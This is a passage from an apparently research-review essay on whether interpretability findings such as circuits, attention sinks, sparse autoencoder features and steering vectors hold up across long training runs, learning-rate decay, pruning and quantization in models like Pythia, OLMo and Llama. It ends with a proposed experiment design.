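The components formed at similar token counts in models of different sizes. Induction heads, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text, appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most models. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion. Two billion tokens is a D/N of 13 for Pythia 160M but 0.7 for Pythia 2.8B, so D/N is a poor predictor of when these heads form. Total tokens predict this better, but training steps would work equally well because every Pythia model used the same batch size. By either measure, a model trained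 on trillions of tokens passes this point very early in training.

The attention heads that perform a task can change later in training. In Pythia 160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens (D/N of 25) and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion (D/N of about 190). The model's main successor head, which helps it continue sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", lost that function near the end of training while another head took it over. The model's performance on the tasks didn't fall.

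Tigges and colleagues worked out the IOI circuit at the end of training, then tested its steps at earlier checkpoints to find out whether the algorithm had changed too. For each step, they disabled the heads that should supply the information, measured the effect on the answer, and divided it by the effect of disabling everything that could feed into that step. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer. Once the circuit had formed, the scores did not shift dramatically in any model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

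The algorithm stayed in place up to a D/N of 1,900 in the smallest of these models and 110 in the largest, which is the best evidence against the sceptic. The learning rate fell during these runs, which usually makes checkpoints hard to compare, but here it could have created a false impression of stability only by cancelling out a real change. However, a claim that a particular head moves names can become false well before training ends.

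Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks might allow a greater variety of algorithms, and that all their models come from one family. The set of components in a circuit fluctuated more than the algorithm did, particularly in the smaller models. For a task of matching pronouns to names, this set changed significantly even late in training.

### Consistency over 4 trillion tokens

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) followed circuits through the much longer training run of OLMo 2 1B. For each prompt, they extracted a circuit made up of the 10% of components that mattered most. They then identified the components that appeared in the circuits for at least 95% of a task's prompts, and measured reuse as the average share of a prompt's circuit that these components cover.

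Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. Most of the decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens, well past the compute-optimal ratio. For the rest of the main training phase, reuse was 19% to 26% on IOI and lower on the other five tasks.

For most of those other tasks, the decline is hard to interpret. Accuracy on addition, school science questions and a multiple-choice task about colours stayed near chance until the final training phase, so there was little successful behaviour for a circuit to explain. IOI is more informative. Li and Subramani removed its circuit, this time built from the top 30% of components, and compared the damage with that from removing equally many randomly chosen ones:

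$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\text{accuracy without random components}-\text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

Necessity was between 50% and 70% from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main phase at 4 trillion. After the final phase, which added about 51 billion tokens, it was 9% to 13%, and reuse on IOI had fallen to 7%. This short phase seems to have changed more than the trillions of tokens before it, as with quantization damage in the larger OLMo 2 models. It combined learning-rate decay with a new text mixture, so the result doesn't show which was responsible.

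These results are consistent with the stability in Pythia. Tigges and colleagues measured whether certain types of head perform each step on average, while Li and Subramani measured whether the same individual components matter for nearly every prompt. A model could keep an algorithm and gain more interchangeable heads to carry it out.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) uses "stability" to mean consistency across variants of a task in one finished model, rather than consistency over training. In Gemma 2 2B, the model used different components for addition depending on which number had more digits, and swapping the order of the numbers could change accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A circuit can be stable over training without being stable across inputs, and a researcher who tests only one prompt template won't see the difference.

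Comparisons between checkpoints also depend heavily on how researchers extract the circuits. Li and Subramani applied two standard methods to the same models and tasks, and the two methods' circuits had an overlap of only 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit). Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained models with about 416 million parameters to choose steps in formal proofs. They found that two checkpoints had very similar circuits when judged by their ten highest-scoring attention heads, but quite different ones when judged by the connections between components. Even the similarity between heads fell sharply when ties were broken at random. Low overlap between a lightly and a heavily trained checkpoint is therefore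 weak evidence that their circuits differ, unless repeated extractions from the same checkpoint agree.

### Sizes, frequencies and the first token

Findings about how large or common something is are the least likely to carry over. Attention sinks seem to keep spreading well past the compute-optimal point, and massive activations grew late in training in Ling-mini but shrank in Pythia 410M. A researcher can expect a heavily trained transformer of ordinary design to have attention sinks and massive activations, but needs to measure their size again for each model.

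These quantities also affect interpretability tools. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 sparse autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B, using dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 features at each of four places in the model's 32 layers. They excluded activations at the beginning-of-text and end-of-text markers from the training data.

They don't explain this choice, but massive activations provide a good reason. Suppose a document has 1,024 tokens and the first token's vector is 100 times as long as each of the others. Its squared length is 10,000 times theirs, so it makes up

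$$\frac{10{,}000}{10{,}000+1{,}023}\approx 91\%$$

of the total. An autoencoder trained to minimise squared error would put most of its effort into one nearly constant vector. Excluding the marker solves most of the problem in Llama 3.1 8B, but a model that also has spikes at full stops or line breaks would need a different filter.

With the markers left out, the method worked at a D/N of about 1,900. He et al. inspected some of the features by hand and found no discernible meaning in about 10% of them. They didn't repeat the procedure on a lightly trained version of the model, so nobody knows whether 10% is high or low for this architecture. They also judged each feature only by the text that activated it most strongly, which tends to make features look cleaner than they are.

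The dictionaries also transferred to the instruction-tuned version of the model, except in the last layer. Replacing the activations of one middle layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the tuned one. He et al. think the increase was smaller in the tuned model because it was tested on chat text, not because the autoencoder fit it better.

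However, a dictionary trained this way doesn't describe the first token. Replacing the residual stream with reconstructions at every position might accidentally remove the first token's massive activation, which can ruin the model's predictions. That damage wouldn't be evidence about the features under study.

The same problem can affect circuits. Li and Subramani found that 14 feed-forward blocks and three attention heads belonged to the circuits for all six tasks in Llama 3.2 3B. One of those heads sends 76% of its attention from the last token to the beginning-of-text marker. Removing that head may damage every task because the model relies on the attention sink, not because the head does anything specific to the tasks.

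### Steering across checkpoints

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream. Researchers can make a vector for a trait by taking the difference between the model's average activations when it expresses the trait and when it expresses the opposite. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* tests whether these vectors survive further training, using 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

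Usable steering vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The vector for evil reached full strength by about 12 billion tokens (a D/N of about 2), while the one for humour barely worked even at the end. Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the final instruction-tuned model, after more than 5 trillion further tokens and several rounds of fine-tuning.

The direction changed during training. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, though this is still well above the 0.02 or so typical of two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space. Vectors from later checkpoints also tended to steer the final model more strongly. An early vector is therefore a weaker version of the final one.

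The intervention worked across checkpoints partly because the researchers scaled it to the model they were steering:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here h is the residual-stream vector, v is the steering vector, μ is the average length of the steered model's residual-stream vectors, and c is a chosen strength. These lengths vary substantially over pretraining, so a steering vector of fixed size might be too weak at one checkpoint and disruptive at another. The study measured μ at the last token of each prompt. If it had averaged over all the tokens of a 50-token prompt, and the first token's vector was 100 times as long as each of the others, μ would have been about three times too large.

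Apertus 8B, whose public checkpoints range from about 26 to about 1,900 tokens per parameter, behaved much the same with one exception. Most early vectors still worked in the instruction-tuned model, but vectors for evil from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect. A finding from a model trained on 1,500 tokens per parameter would therefore have failed in the finished model at 1,900. The cause could be something in the last part of pretraining, which includes the learning-rate decay, or in the fine-tuning that followed.

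*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found that a simple measurement predicts where steering works. It measures how well two concepts separate when the model's output matrix is applied to an intermediate layer's activations. In five models, from Pythia 2.8B with a D/N of about 110 to an 8-billion-parameter Llama, this measurement correlated with steering success at 0.86 to 0.91. The best layer wasn't always in the middle. In Gemma 2 2B and the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 1B, steering at the layer chosen by this measurement redirected the model's answers, while steering at the middle layer had no effect.

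A failed steering attempt in an overtrained model is weak evidence that training length caused the failure. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested seven ways of constructing the prompts used to compute a steering vector. All seven worked on average, but the vectors often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual inputs. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, which researchers can check before attributing a failure to overtraining.

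Longer training may make it harder to override a model's knowledge through its prompt. *LMEnt* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that went through its training text six times. At successive checkpoints, the researchers tested whether the model would accept a substitute fact given in the prompt, such as a different capital for France. At the first checkpoint, it did so 58% to 78% of the time. After about one pass, the model resisted substitutes for facts whose subject and answer often occurred together in the text. For weaker associations, the acceptance rate fell, partly recovered and fell again. Repeating the same text probably strengthens such associations more than new text would, so these results may overstate the effect in a model like Llama 3 8B.

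### Editing, pruning and quantizing weights

The case for doubting that findings carry over is strongest for interventions on weights. Springer and colleagues found that adding noise of a fixed size to the weights does more harm after longer pretraining, and evidence on learning-rate decay suggests that finished models are also more sensitive than mid-run checkpoints. A weight edit that is harmless in a mid-run checkpoint could therefore damage the final model, even if both use the same circuit.

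Pruning, which removes weights or whole layers, provides some indirect evidence. *GPTailor* (2025) removes layers and combines the remaining ones with layers from fine-tuned versions of the same model. Llama 3 8B kept about 84% of its benchmark performance after losing nine layers, while Llama 2 7B kept 92% in a similar test. But the models differ in more than D/N, so this comparison has the same confounds as the quantization damage comparison.

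*Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) similarly compares Llama 3.1 8B with LLaDA 8B, a model that fills in masked words instead of predicting the next one. LLaDA started with lower accuracy but lost less when compressed. With half the weights pruned, it scored almost twice as high as Llama on GSM8K, and it also scored higher on that benchmark when both were quantized to 4 bits. LLaDA was trained on about 2.3 trillion tokens, far fewer than Llama, but its training objective is so different that the result can't be attributed to token count.

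For interpretability, it matters whether compression preserves a model's features, not only its benchmark scores. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compares magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, with Wanda, which also factors in how large the inputs to each weight usually are. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the original and pruned models, and counted a feature as surviving if the pruned model's autoencoder contained a close match.

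| Model | Weights removed | Features surviving with Wanda | Features surviving with magnitude pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 20% | 84% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 | 30% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 | 30% | 79% | 21% |
| Llama | 50% | 71% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 | 60% | 17% | 1% |

Some of this loss may come from the autoencoders' dependence on the random seed. The gap between the methods is more convincing. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) offers an explanation. If pruning changes a weight matrix by ΔW and the inputs x have an uncentred covariance matrix Σ, the expected squared change in the output is

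$$\mathbb{E}\|\Delta W x\|^2 = \mathrm{Tr}(\Delta W\,\Sigma\,\Delta W^{\top})$$

Magnitude pruning minimises the sum of the squared weights it removes, which equals this expression only if Σ is the identity matrix, meaning that all inputs are uncorrelated and equally large. Magnitude pruning works well in that case, but models with a few very large channels are far from it. Suppose one weight is 0.1 and usually multiplies an input of 20, while another is 0.5 and multiplies an input of 1. The first contributes 2 to the output and the second contributes 0.5, but magnitude pruning removes the first because it is the smaller weight.

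The same study found that averages over all features understate the damage. In tests that intervene on selected features, magnitude pruning lowered scores by up to 60% on one measure and 80% on another in the worst-affected layers. With Wanda and a third method, SparseGPT, scores stayed within 15% to 25% of the originals. The middle layers, where researchers often look for abstract features, were the most sensitive.

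*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) reports that quantization and pruning damage similar features, and that good behavioural scores are not enough to show that findings from a full-precision model still hold in its quantized copy. Someone who finds a feature in the 16-bit Llama 3 8B and wants to use it to monitor a 4-bit version should test it again there. However, none of these compression studies compares the same model at low and high D/N, so they don't show that overtraining makes features more fragile.

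Direct edits to stored facts are the least tested. Nobody seems to have applied the same edit to a series of pretraining checkpoints. Li and Subramani's results suggest that editing a whole weight matrix may affect many unrelated tasks, regardless of how long the model has trained. Removing a task's circuit of attention heads and feed-forward blocks hurt that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. For circuits made of individual neurons, the gap was 29.4 points, but few of those neurons recurred from prompt to prompt.

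### A comparison that would isolate the effect

To separate overtraining from its confounds, researchers could train one 1-billion-parameter architecture on one text mixture at a constant learning rate, to 20 billion and 2 trillion tokens (20 and 2,000 tokens per parameter). Before each endpoint, they would branch off a second run that lowers the learning rate to zero over the last tenth of the tokens. This would give four models, two at each token count.

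The fifth model would be larger and compute-optimal, with the same loss as the heavily trained small one. By the refitted Chinchilla law, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens and a 4.3-billion-parameter model trained on 86 billion tokens should both reach a loss of about 2.24. The researchers would have to adjust the larger model's token count during training, because the prediction won't be exact for their text.

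| Models compared | What is the same | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| D/N of 20 and 2,000, both at a constant rate | Size, text, learning rate | An effect of longer training without decay |
| D/N of 20, with and without decay | Size, text, token count | What decay does to a lightly trained model |
| D/N of 2,000, with and without decay | Size, text, token count | What decay does to a heavily trained model |
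| 1B at a D/N of 2,000 and 4.3B at 20, both with decay | Loss, text, type of schedule | An effect that better prediction can't explain |

The four small models would also show whether extra tokens make a model more vulnerable to decay, which SmolLM3's single decay could not. If M is some measurement, such as the damage from a fixed amount of noise, the quantity to compute is

$$(M_{2000,\,\text{decay}}-M_{2000,\,\text{constant}})-(M_{20,\,\text{decay}}-M_{20,\,\text{constant}})$$

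A value near zero would mean decay has the same effect after 2 trillion tokens as after 20 billion. A large positive value would mean long training does harm mostly by making the later decay worse, even if the constant-rate models look alike.

The larger model helps to interpret a failure. Suppose a steering method works in the small model at a D/N of 20 but not at 2,000. If it also fails in the larger model, the likely reason is that both models predict text better than the lightly trained small model. If it works in the larger model, the better explanation is that the small model was trained heavily for its size. The method may still work in the larger model because of that model's size, but small size alone can't explain the failure, because the method worked in the lightly trained small model.

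Some confounds would remain. The learning-rate decay lasts 2 billion tokens in the short run and 200 billion in the long one, so the long run also needs a version with a 2-billion-token decay. Weight decay also acts over a hundred times as many steps in the long run, and an additional run with weaker weight decay would show how much that matters. Massive activations appear in different channels with different random seeds, so the researchers should train each model with at least two seeds.

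Training the whole set with one seed would take about 1.6×10²² FLOPs by the usual estimate, roughly 2% of the compute used to train Llama 3 8B. That is expensive for a university group but a small expense for a company that trains its own models.

### What researchers can test on released checkpoints

Apertus 8B already comes close to part of this design because its public checkpoints cover a long stretch of training at a constant learning rate. A researcher could measure the sink ratio and extract the IOI circuit at several points in that stretch and again after the decay, as Rofin and colleagues did with their noise test. They would still need to check whether the text mixture changed along the way. They could also make the same comparison before and after the decay in SmolLM3, and use the versions of Pythia 410M with different seeds to estimate how much difference to expect from chance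 alone.

These tests need little compute. Tigges and colleagues used only 70 prompts for IOI. It makes sense to extract each circuit at least twice, with different prompts, and to look for heads by function rather than position, since another head may have taken over the function.

Without early checkpoints of Llama 3 8B, researchers can only repeat the original experiment on the finished model. In a steering test, they should scale the vector to match the norm of ordinary tokens' activations, leave the first token unsteered, and include a random vector of the same norm as a control. If people will use the model at 4 bits, researchers should also run the test on the 4-bit copy.
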